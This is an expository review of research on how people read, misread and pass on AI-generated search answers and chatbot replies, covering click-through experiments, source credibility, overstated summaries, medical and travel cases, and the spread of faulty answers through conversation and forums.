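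This was a small study of people aged 18 to 39, most of whom had little experience with chatbots. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues also suspect that being observed made participants check more carefully than usual. That could have increased checking in both formats, but it doesn't easily explain why the same people checked differently in each.

### What people click in everyday searches

In ordinary browsing, people rarely click through from a generated answer. Chapekis and colleagues followed the Pew panel through March 2025 and found that users clicked a ranked result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Users clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. The team counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

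Users also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview, compared with 16% without. The researchers counted a session as over if the user left the browser for at least five seconds, so somebody who gave up, answered a message or went to ask a friend would count the same as somebody who had found what they wanted.

These comparisons are observational, and Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of queries than others, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the wording and length of the query and for differences between users. The associations remained. The model's estimates imply that an overview raised the odds of ending the session by about 60% to 80% for queries that weren't questions, but only about 20% to 30% for questions. People who typed a question were more likely to end the session even without an overview, perhaps because an excerpt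 or featured snippet had given them an answer.

Agarwal and Sen provide stronger evidence because they randomly assigned people to different versions of Google. Of their 1,065 participants, 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Each person took part for up to two weeks.

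On searches that would normally show an overview, hiding it raised clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. The share of searches with no click to an outside website fell from 72% to 54%. On searches that wouldn't have shown an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Hiding overviews didn't reliably change the number of searches.

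Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where hiding them raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60. Hiding overviews that would have appeared lower down raised clicks only from 0.68 to 0.69. Overviews may have little effect once people have seen the ordinary results. But Google may place them lower for queries where people want to visit a website anyway.

Many of the lost clicks were probably visits to look up a simple fact that the overview had already supplied correctly, so the drop in clicks doesn't show that people became less careful. But when an overview didn't address the user's question, clicking through to a page could have helped them notice the mistake.

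### Why satisfaction did not change

At the end of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with and without AI Overviews rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it almost identically, at around 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews take visitors from websites without measurably improving the user's experience.

Another possibility is that the overviews helped, but too little for people to notice. Among participants who completed the two weeks, hiding the overviews led to an average of 7.6 extra clicks per person, or about one every two days. Few people would rate Google lower because of that. More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so those without overviews had no reason to think that anything was missing. Participants were also rating Google as a whole, and more than half of their searches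 would not have shown an overview.

This seems to conflict with Spatharioti and colleagues' laboratory experiment, in which people rated AI search 4.41 and the search engine 3.10. But those participants had to find and combine four measurements for each decision, and a generated answer saves much more effort on such a task than on an ordinary search, such as looking up a train time. The search engine in that experiment was also simplified and returned only links and descriptions, while Agarwal and Sen's participants still had the rest of Google's results page.

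The participants who had to use AI Mode were clearly less satisfied, with ratings of about 3. This is weak evidence against conversational search, because they had not chosen it and many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it. But their lower ratings do show that the survey could pick up a large change in people's experience, so it should also have picked up a large benefit from AI Overviews. Most likely, the benefit is real but small for most everyday searches.

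Like satisfaction surveys in general, these ratings also don't capture faults that users haven't noticed. Overviews could have misled some users and saved others a lot of time without changing the average rating.

### The faults of lists

AI Overviews should be compared with how people actually use search results, not with an ideal reader who works through the whole page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, for searches where an overview would appear at the top, the group without overviews made 0.60 clicks per search, including 0.23 on the first ordinary result, or nearly two fifths. The group with overviews made 0.32 clicks per search, including 0.12 on the first ordinary result, which is about the same share. The overviews therefore reduced clicks without making people more or less reliant on the first result.

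The first result is often the best one, so choosing it can be sensible. Someone who opens only that page still lets Google choose the source, much as someone reading an overview does, but the person who opens the page at least sees the original and knows there were alternatives.

Liu and colleagues' simulation showed that a reader who accepts the first definite answer can do worse with a list of results than with an AI summary when the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no". The correct answer to the traveller's yes-or-no question is also "no", so a hurried look through the results could easily lead to a false "yes".

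More searching doesn't always help people judge whether information is accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

Lists also let people look for the answer they want. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found that 16 of their 30 participants favoured information that fitted their existing beliefs, and the same 16 did so on both Google and Bing Chat. One man who believed that only reusable utensils were acceptable searched Google for the disadvantages of bamboo ones, then asked Bing Chat the same thing. Both tools may have answered the question he typed, but the friend he was advising had asked whether bamboo or recyclable plastic was better for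 the environment.

### Which format uses more credible sources

AI Overviews would partly make up for hiding the alternatives if they relied on better sources than people find for themselves. The two largest studies have conflicting results on this. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the rest of the page, while Aral and colleagues found that they were less credible.

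Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.611. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. They divided sites into high and low credibility and counted medium-rated sites as low.

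Xu and colleagues suggest that these broad categories miss differences between sites. But when they repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy, overviews still scored higher. A measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no reliable difference. The choice of rating therefore probably explains only a small part of the conflict.

Which links the researchers counted matters more. Xu and colleagues collected about 242,000 first-page links from some 7,600 searches, or around 32 per page, far more than the seven to ten ordinary results that Agarwal and Sen saw on most pages. Half of the links led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. Many of them were probably videos and social media posts that a reader would pass on the way down the page. When Xu and colleagues counted only the links near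 the top, the advantage of the overviews disappeared:

| First-page links included | Average score of overview citations | Average score of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All links | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The scores for overviews vary slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one rated site on both sides.)

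The studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues took their English queries mostly from public sets of questions, ran them as if from 243 countries and territories, and finished in November 2025. Xu and colleagues used trending searches from a few months later, about half of them on sport. Google may have started choosing better sources in between, or it may choose better sources for sports news than for general questions.

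Both studies left out many sites because they had no rating. Aral and colleagues had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites in each format, and Xu and colleagues had them for 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the first-page links. The ratings were also designed mainly for news outlets, so they are of limited use for judging a rail timetable or a hospital's advice page.

The sources behind an AI Overview are probably about as credible as the first few search results, and they have a clearer advantage over results further down the page. But a credible site can still supply the answer to a similar question instead of the one the user asked. The article that gave 10:30 p.m. as the end of the 2025 Oscars would have the same credibility score whichever year's ceremony the user asked about.

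## Misreading an answer and acting on it

A traveller who asks whether the 9:10 to Leeds runs on Sundays can read a true answer and still turn up for a train that doesn't run. If the answer is "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays", the traveller may not notice that it leaves out the 9:10. The traveller may also misread an answer that does address the question, such as "The 9:10 runs daily except on Sundays", by skimming it and taking in only "runs daily".

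Comparing the answer with the question would reveal a mismatch, and rereading the answer would correct a misreading, but neither would expose a false "yes". We need the exact wording of the question and the answer to work out afterwards which of these errors happened, and nobody has published either for the two best-known cases.

### How people misread a sound answer

The simplest misreading is overlooking a qualifier. Suppose an AI Overview gives a dose of ibuprofen "for adults", and a parent overlooks those two words and gives that dose to a four-year-old. The error is in the parent's reading, but if the overview had left those words out, the answer would have been at fault.

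Readers can also assume that a link between two things means one causes the other. Lung cancer is more common among people who carry a cigarette lighter, but throwing away the lighter wouldn't lower their risk, because smoking causes the cancer. Few people would make that mistake, but "People who walk to work have lower blood pressure" is harder to judge. Walking may well lower blood pressure, but healthy people may also be more likely to walk. Phrases such as "is linked to" and "is associated with" leave both explanations open.

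A result for a group may not hold for a particular reader. Suppose a pill lowers the risk of a heart attack over ten years from 4% to 3%. Of 100 people who take the pill, 96 would have had no heart attack anyway, three have one despite the pill, and one avoids it. A reader told that the pill "cuts the risk by a quarter" may think it protects everyone who takes it. If the trial enrolled only people over 50, a reader aged 30 can't assume the same benefit.

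Finally, people may take "no evidence found" to mean "shown false". Suppose a trial gave a supplement to 300 people and found no evidence of liver damage. If the supplement harmed one person in 1,000, a trial of this size would still include no affected person about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was likely to find the thing if it existed. For example, if a 9:10 train isn't in the complete Sunday timetable, it almost certainly doesn't run that day.

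### How broadly readers take a finding

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to some of these limits. The researchers showed 432 people 18 one-sentence research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each conclusion appeared in this form, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people in the study to everyone. The researchers also collected 100 sets of ratings from two chatbots.

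Across the whole sample, the past tense lowered the ratings by an average of 0.36 points and hedges by 0.30. So readers notice qualifiers, at least when they read only one sentence. They probably miss qualifiers more easily in a long reply, as readers probably missed some of the corrections in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

Laypeople, defined as people with no more than an undergraduate degree, interpreted the bare statements more broadly than specialists did. Their ratings were 0.32 points higher than psychologists' and 0.48 points higher than biomedical researchers'. The past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's.

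These gaps don't measure error, because the bare statement about statins doesn't specify how many people benefit. The specialists may also have known more about how such studies work. But scientists can expect many readers to interpret a sentence more broadly than they intended. The experiment did not test whether readers mistake associations for causes, or missing evidence for disproof.

### Summaries that overstate the research

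Sometimes a reader never sees the qualifier because the AI system has dropped it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
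- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The newer models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them more often:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
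| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and, across all the abstracts and models, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why.

People who summarize research also exaggerate, so the researchers compared three of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new articles for other doctors. On the same 100 articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the original articles in this respect. The models might have compared better with press releases, because expert summaries are a demanding standard.

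One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional favourable factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary said that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". A woman who concludes from this that changing her habits will protect her has read the summary correctly, but the summary presents an association as a cause.

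An overstated summary makes a claim that its source doesn't support, and a reader can discover this only by opening the source. It is therefore different from a misreading, and it usually isn't a mismatch either, since it addresses the question. Overstatement and misreading can also combine, as when a model drops "over 26 weeks" from a finding and the reader then overlooks the "may" that remains.

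The percentages in the table probably overstate the problem. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as broadening the claim even if the evidence justifies the change, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it did. The later experiment suggests that such changes affect readers, but only by about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

The models are also old, from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones may have the same tendency. When Peters and colleagues asked which of four wordings best reported a moderately strong result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests". Choosing a wording is a different task from writing a summary, so this is only indirect evidence about newer models.

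### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

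Once he had improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but found only advice about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The doctors report that the patient had read in his conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". They never saw the conversation, so they could only guess at the context. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

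At least three different exchanges would fit the report. The man may have asked what can replace chloride and got an answer about chemistry or cleaning. That answer would have addressed his question, and he would have misread it by applying it to food. Or he may have asked what to eat instead of table salt, got the same answer, and not noticed that it didn't address his question. Or ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, in which case he read the answer correctly but it was false.

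The first possibility seems the most likely, though the evidence is thin. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A general question could therefore have produced such an answer, but this doesn't show that the man asked one. Taylor's librarians would probably have asked him why he wanted to know, and learned that he planned to eat the replacement.

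Later accounts are more definite than the doctors were about the chatbot's role. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says the man made the substitution "following advice from the AI chatbot", although it also quotes the doctors' statement that nobody can know what the chatbot told him. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes a *New York Post* headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalizing the report.

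### The couple who didn't need a visa

The second case had milder consequences. In August 2025, the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her partner, Alejandro Cid, missed a flight to Puerto Rico, a US territory. NDTV reports that airline staff would not let them board without an ESTA, an online travel authorization that the United States requires of visitors from countries in its visa waiver programme.

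In a video filmed at the airport, Caldass described asking ChatGPT whether they needed a visa. The Olive Press' *Don’t trust ChatGPT* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I always do research, but I asked ChatGPT, and it said no." That answer was correct, because Spanish citizens don't need a visa for Puerto Rico.

If that was the whole exchange, the answer matched the question. It was true and settled the question completely, but it wasn't useful. Caldass misread "no visa" as "no paperwork", which the answer did not state. The misreading is understandable because, on Grice's account of conversation, a helpful person who knew about the ESTA would have mentioned it, so a bare "no" suggests that there is nothing else to do.

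Her question, "Do we need a visa?", was also too narrow, because she needed to know which documents would get them onto the plane. If she had asked "What do we need to enter Puerto Rico?", the reply "You don't need a visa" would have been a mismatch, because it answers a similar question and leaves out any other documents they need.

Her account is the only evidence of what ChatGPT told her. Ata, in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, writes only that it "allegedly omitted" the ESTA. According to TVOvermind's *Tearful Influencer Blames ChatGPT For Missed Flight*, other people who asked ChatGPT about travelling from Spain to Puerto Rico got replies that mentioned the ESTA. Hers may not have, since the same question can produce different replies. If it did, she misread the answer by overlooking part of it.

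### Where medical advice got lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how often information is lost or misunderstood between a chatbot and its user, in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models. Others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

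Given a whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the information disappeared:

| Stage at which a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
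| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between participant and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

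Part of the first loss came from what people typed, since an answer can address an incomplete question and still miss the illness. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message described only part of the problem, and in nine of those the participant never added further symptoms. Some people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

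The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a minor detail in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. These answers were mismatches, but the researchers do not report whether the participants noticed. Elsewhere in the experiment, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but wrongly told the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that person could have followed without misreading it.

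Most of the loss after the conversation probably wasn't due to misreading. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A participant who reads "this could be a migraine or meningitis" and settles on migraine may have understood every word but had no way to choose. The experiment doesn't separate such people from those who skimmed past the right suggestion or didn't believe it.

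When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. So some of the loss depends on how people read, choose and describe things, although the simulated patient may also have drawn on its own medical knowledge.

Using a chatbot made people worse at identifying the problem. People who used other sources instead had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. But chatbots didn't measurably change how well people decided what to do, and both groups were right less than half the time.

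Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Better medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already knew the conditions. A newer model might do better by asking more questions before it answers and making its main recommendation clearer, but only a new experiment with real users could show whether it does. The participants were also acting, whereas someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain.

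### Influence without misreading

A summary can change people's minds even if they read it accurately. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same mix of results, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had been told to write from the results, mentioning only the benefits or only the harms.

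Participants then rated the practice on six-point scales such as "harmful" to "beneficial". Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.375 points more favourable, and those who read about harms were 0.398 points less favourable. Each difference is about 8% of the scale's range. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and their support for policies by about a third of a point. Summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either.

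This shows that the summaries influenced participants, but not that participants misread them. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, so even someone who understood one perfectly would be likely to move toward its position. The researchers never asked participants what they had read in the summary, and a rating of how "wise" raw milk is can't be right or wrong the way a belief about the summary's contents can. To detect misreading, they would have had to ask, for example, whether, according to the summary, raw milk *may* reduce the risk of asthma or *does* reduce it.

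The experiment is closer to the other route. One of the imitation pages displayed the query "what should i know about raw milk?", and a summary that lists only benefits answers just part of that question. Participants could have noticed this, because the same page showed results about the harms. Some may have noticed and been influenced anyway. Everything in the summaries was already in the results, so the change must have come from which points the summaries included and how prominently they presented them.

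The shift was modest, and the researchers measured it within minutes. Participants had not chosen the topic or typed the query, and they couldn't open the results. People making a real decision might read further and change their minds less, or they might stop at the summary, as many searchers do.

### What people gain from AI answers

The features that make generated answers easy to misread also make them useful. Summaries leave out detail, but Xu, Dash and colleagues cite research in which readers of summaries remembered and learned more than readers of the full texts. The experiments on video questions and car comparisons also found that AI tools can make people more accurate or save them time when the answers are right.

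In health, the benefits are plausible but harder to measure. About a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to DeVerna and colleagues. In a survey earlier that year, 65% of people who used AI this way said getting information quickly was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. A chatbot can put a diagnosis into plain words and explain it as many times as the patient likes. For people who can't afford a doctor or don't speak the local language well, it may be the only advice available. None of this shows that people end up healthier or better informed, and Bean and colleagues found no such gain with 2024 models.

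Serious harm may be rare, but having only two well-known cases among so many users is poor evidence that it is. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a bad prescription leaves a note in a patient's file, whereas usually only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Someone who took false comfort from an answer may never connect it with a late diagnosis. Benefits go unrecorded too, since no journal publishes a case report about a person who read an answer correctly and saw a doctor in time.

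## How a misread answer spreads in conversation and on forums

A traveller who has mistaken "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" for an answer about the 9:10 might tell their sister that evening, "The 9:10 runs on Sundays, I looked it up." This is false, even though the text on the screen was true. The sister can't spot the mistake by comparing the claim with the question, because the claim answers it exactly. She would need to check a timetable, but she has less reason to do so because the traveller says they already looked it up.

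A misreading spreads in much the same way. If a traveller overlooks "except on Sundays" and passes the answer on to a sister, the traveller can still reread the original, but the sister has only the traveller's account.

### What people leave out of a retelling

In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured what survives when one person passes information to another, using online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. One group listened to two roughly one-minute recorded opinions, one about house prices in an unnamed US city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer. Each opinion predicted a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some recordings, the two kinds of speaker differed only in phrases such as "definitely" and "possibly". In others, the reliable speaker was also fluent and cited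 respectable evidence, while the unreliable one stumbled and admitted having no relevant credentials.

Participants then recorded their own version of each opinion as a voice message. One in ten could win $20, and their chances were best if their message changed listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original. This gave them a reason to pass on the speaker's doubts as well as the prediction.

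Nearly all the messages included the prediction, but only about a third gave any sign of how reliable it was. Even among the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability, so people did not leave it out for lack of time.

Other participants heard either an original or a retelling and judged what the first speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was. For the originals, changing the prediction from a fall to a rise shifted judgements of what was predicted by 1.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). After a retelling, the same change shifted them by 0.88, so roughly a third of the information was lost. Changing the speaker from unreliable to reliable shifted judgements of reliability by 1.18 standard deviations for the originals but only 0.12 after a retelling, a loss of about nine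 tenths.

Retelling made shaky forecasts seem more reliable and solid ones less reliable, so the two became hard to tell apart. People who heard the original forecasts changed their minds about twice as much in response to a reliable speaker as to an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings responded about equally to both.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, the people who recorded the messages remembered well how reliable the speaker was, and they considered it as important as the prediction. *Lost in Transmission* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 63% of participants chose to have their bonus depend on passing on reliability. Reliability apparently didn't come to mind while they were talking. When text on the recording screen reminded them to mention both, they lost no more information about reliability than about the prediction.

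Listeners rarely give such a reminder. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was. The traveller's sister will probably ask "Does it run?" rather than "How do you know?"

The researchers also give a real example from financial advice. The "4% rule" for spending retirement savings began as a finding in a 1994 paper. Its author warned that extrapolating from the data was dangerous, and he later said he was surprised at how quickly people had dropped his caveats.

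The experiment used spoken forecasts from strangers, not AI answers, and required everyone to pass the forecast on. The qualifiers people left out were those that indicate how far to trust a claim, such as "possibly" and "according to one study". The experiment did not test qualifiers that limit what a claim is about, such as "in adults" and "except on Sundays". People might keep these more often because they are part of the claim itself.

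### Messages passed between AI systems

Information may go through several AI systems before a person reads it. For example, one program might condense a news report and another might rewrite the result for a different audience. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) simulated a long chain of such steps in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only the resulting message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 passes. They ran each chain 100 times.

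One of the texts was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, such as names, dates, quotations and hedges. On average, about nine survived, and the article shrank to around 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 passes. The city's name survived in every chain, but half the hedges were gone after one pass, and quotations disappeared within a few. The original article included a councillor's warning that the budget was likely to increase. Without the hedge or the councillor's name, a reader can't tell that this was one opponent's prediction.

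However, hedges did not disappear from every kind of text. The researchers also wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. They scored each version's assertiveness from 0 to 10, and the starting scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 passes, all ten had moved close to 4.4. The tentative versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so, much like the forecasts that people retold.

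In each of several reading experiments, about 200 people then read either an original text or the version from the end of a chain. For the most tentative sweetener passage, people who read the end-of-chain version found it more credible than people who read the original did (4.42 against 3.78 out of 7) and were more willing to share it (4.20 against 3.19). They were no more willing to use sweeteners. The sharing scores reflect only what people said they would do.

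The missing hedges may not explain these ratings, because readers also rated the overconfident passage as more credible after the chain had toned it down. Readers may prefer moderate, polished writing. The tentative original was also an extreme case, full of phrases such as "might be considered by some". A normal "may" would probably put off fewer readers.

On four factual questions about the library article, readers averaged 81% correct after the original but only 42% after the shortened version. Most of the answers they missed had been cut from the text. Only 1% could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan. Readers sensed that something was missing and rated the shortened version as less informative, but they couldn't know what had been cut.

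Most information goes through far fewer than a hundred passes before it reaches a search page. The early losses matter more for AI Overviews, because even a single summary can drop a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee found this when they asked chatbots to summarize medical abstracts once.

### Advice based on an AI answer

People often use what they have just read to advise someone else. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web links in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Those who read a summary developed shallower knowledge, even when both groups saw the same core facts. The summary readers then wrote sparser and less original advice, which recipients were less likely to adopt.

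The researchers think people who search the web learn more because they have to find and combine sources. Melumad (2025) argues in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people learn less when they can easily get a polished answer. But participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, as PsyPost notes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Someone advising a friend about a real illness may read more carefully and write more.

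Sparse advice has less room for conditions and exceptions, so a misread answer could lose its remaining qualifiers when someone passes it on. But if recipients find such advice less convincing, fewer of them will act on it. Readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study were more willing to share a text after AI systems had rewritten it, so pasting an AI answer into a message may be more persuasive than explaining it in one's own words. This is a guess, because neither team compared the two.

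It is unclear how often people repeat AI answers to others. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 58% said using language models had made them more confident about discussing medical subjects. Confidence probably makes people more willing to pass on what they have read, but the figure doesn't show how often these students did so or whether what they passed on was right.

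### What patients bring to a forum

On a forum, unlike in a private conversation, many people can read a post and reply to it. Feng He (2026), in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, studied 337 threads that mentioned AI on House086, China's largest online community for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their caregivers. The threads were posted between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2026. Their number rose from fewer than two a month to more than 17 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular model in early 2025.

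In 81.6% of the threads, members responded to at least part of what the poster wanted, such as information or comfort. But in 73.3%, nobody commented on the AI. When members did discuss it, they expressed caution more often than endorsement. In 76 threads, somebody asked members to judge between conflicting sources, which included an AI answer in 69 cases. Members still didn't address the AI in 71% of these 76 threads, almost as often as in the threads overall.

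Members did not necessarily miss 73% of the errors, since some AI answers were presumably right and a few threads had no replies. Members can also correct a false answer without mentioning where it came from. One young caregiver had asked an AI tool about a parent's scan and read that survival was unlikely, although doctors had not yet confirmed the diagnosis. Other members described their own recoveries, and some added that AI had frightened them too. The caregiver decided to wait for the laboratory results and a specialist's advice.

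Members corrected an AI answer most directly when they could check it. Another caregiver asked whether national insurance had begun to cover an expensive lymphoma drug, and later said that the information had come from a chatbot. One member had searched for the news and could not find it, and another confirmed that patients still paid the whole cost.

A third thread concerned a patient whose doctor had advised against a treatment that an AI tool strongly recommended. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms and that advice about one might not apply to the other, because only one carried a particular risk for people with weakened immune systems. A reader could easily mistake an answer about one form for an answer about the other. The patient went to other doctors, who acted in line with the AI tool's recommendation.

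Members could also make things worse. A patient panicked after an AI tool described a laboratory result as dangerously low. Without checking, one member offered the comforting explanation that the tool had misread the report. Feng He looked at the uploaded image and found no sign of a misreading, and the result was abnormal enough to cause concern.

How people presented an AI answer affected how much attention it got. Fewer than 7% of posts that asked for information, emotional support or a judgement between sources went without a relevant response, compared with 24.3% of posts that offered information. Some of the posts offering information contained AI-written summaries of new drugs and trials, in the style of an expert review but without traceable sources. A worried question therefore seems more likely to attract a correction than a confident tip does.

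The evidence comes from one forum and one researcher, who used a language model to label the threads and checked the labels by hand. No second person labelled the threads independently. The researcher also didn't count how many of the AI answers were wrong or failed to address the question, so the study can't show what share of faulty answers the forum caught.

### ChatGPT in a football debate

People in an argument have a different reason to post AI text: they want to win. For *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans to debate whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better player. They set up a small forum and ran 13 sessions, each designed for two opponents and a third person who joined halfway through. Participants could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, but no other outside source.

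The posts began to resemble one another. In one session, a Ronaldo supporter asked ChatGPT for a paragraph, edited it slightly and posted it. His opponent pasted the post into ChatGPT and asked for a reply in favour of Messi. The reply had much the same structure as the first post, and the opponent used it for his own. The 2016 European Championship final came up six times in that session. Someone reading the thread might have concluded from the repetition that several people had independently thought the match important.

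Most of the statistics in the debates came from ChatGPT, and participants chose those that suited them. One participant asked for figures from two competitions but posted only the Champions League totals, which were 140 goals in 183 matches for Ronaldo and 129 in 163 for Messi. The participant concluded that Ronaldo was better. Those totals were not enough to establish who was better, and Messi had scored slightly more often, with 0.79 goals per match against Ronaldo's 0.77.

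The experiment shows how people can strip an AI answer of its context, but not how often they do so by mistake. Its rules encouraged one-sided posts, and the ban on other sources explains much of the reliance on ChatGPT for statistics. Several participants also drew on their own knowledge, writing about matches they remembered or events they had attended, and some avoided ChatGPT for recent seasons because they expected it to be out of date.

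### From a post to a summary and back

AI systems also take material from forums, so a faulty claim can circulate between the two. An AI system uses someone's forum post in an answer, and another person posts that answer on a forum, where an AI system may find it again.

The best-known case dates from May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews were new. When people searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, AI Overviews suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced this to an 11-year-old joke in a Reddit thread. The overview addressed the question, and a source contained the suggestion, but the system had treated a joke as advice. Reddit users soon returned to the thread to report Google's answer, and others added more strange answers from AI Overviews. A person reading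 the thread would see that they were making fun of Google, but an AI system that retrieved a few comments out of context might find only more mentions of glue.

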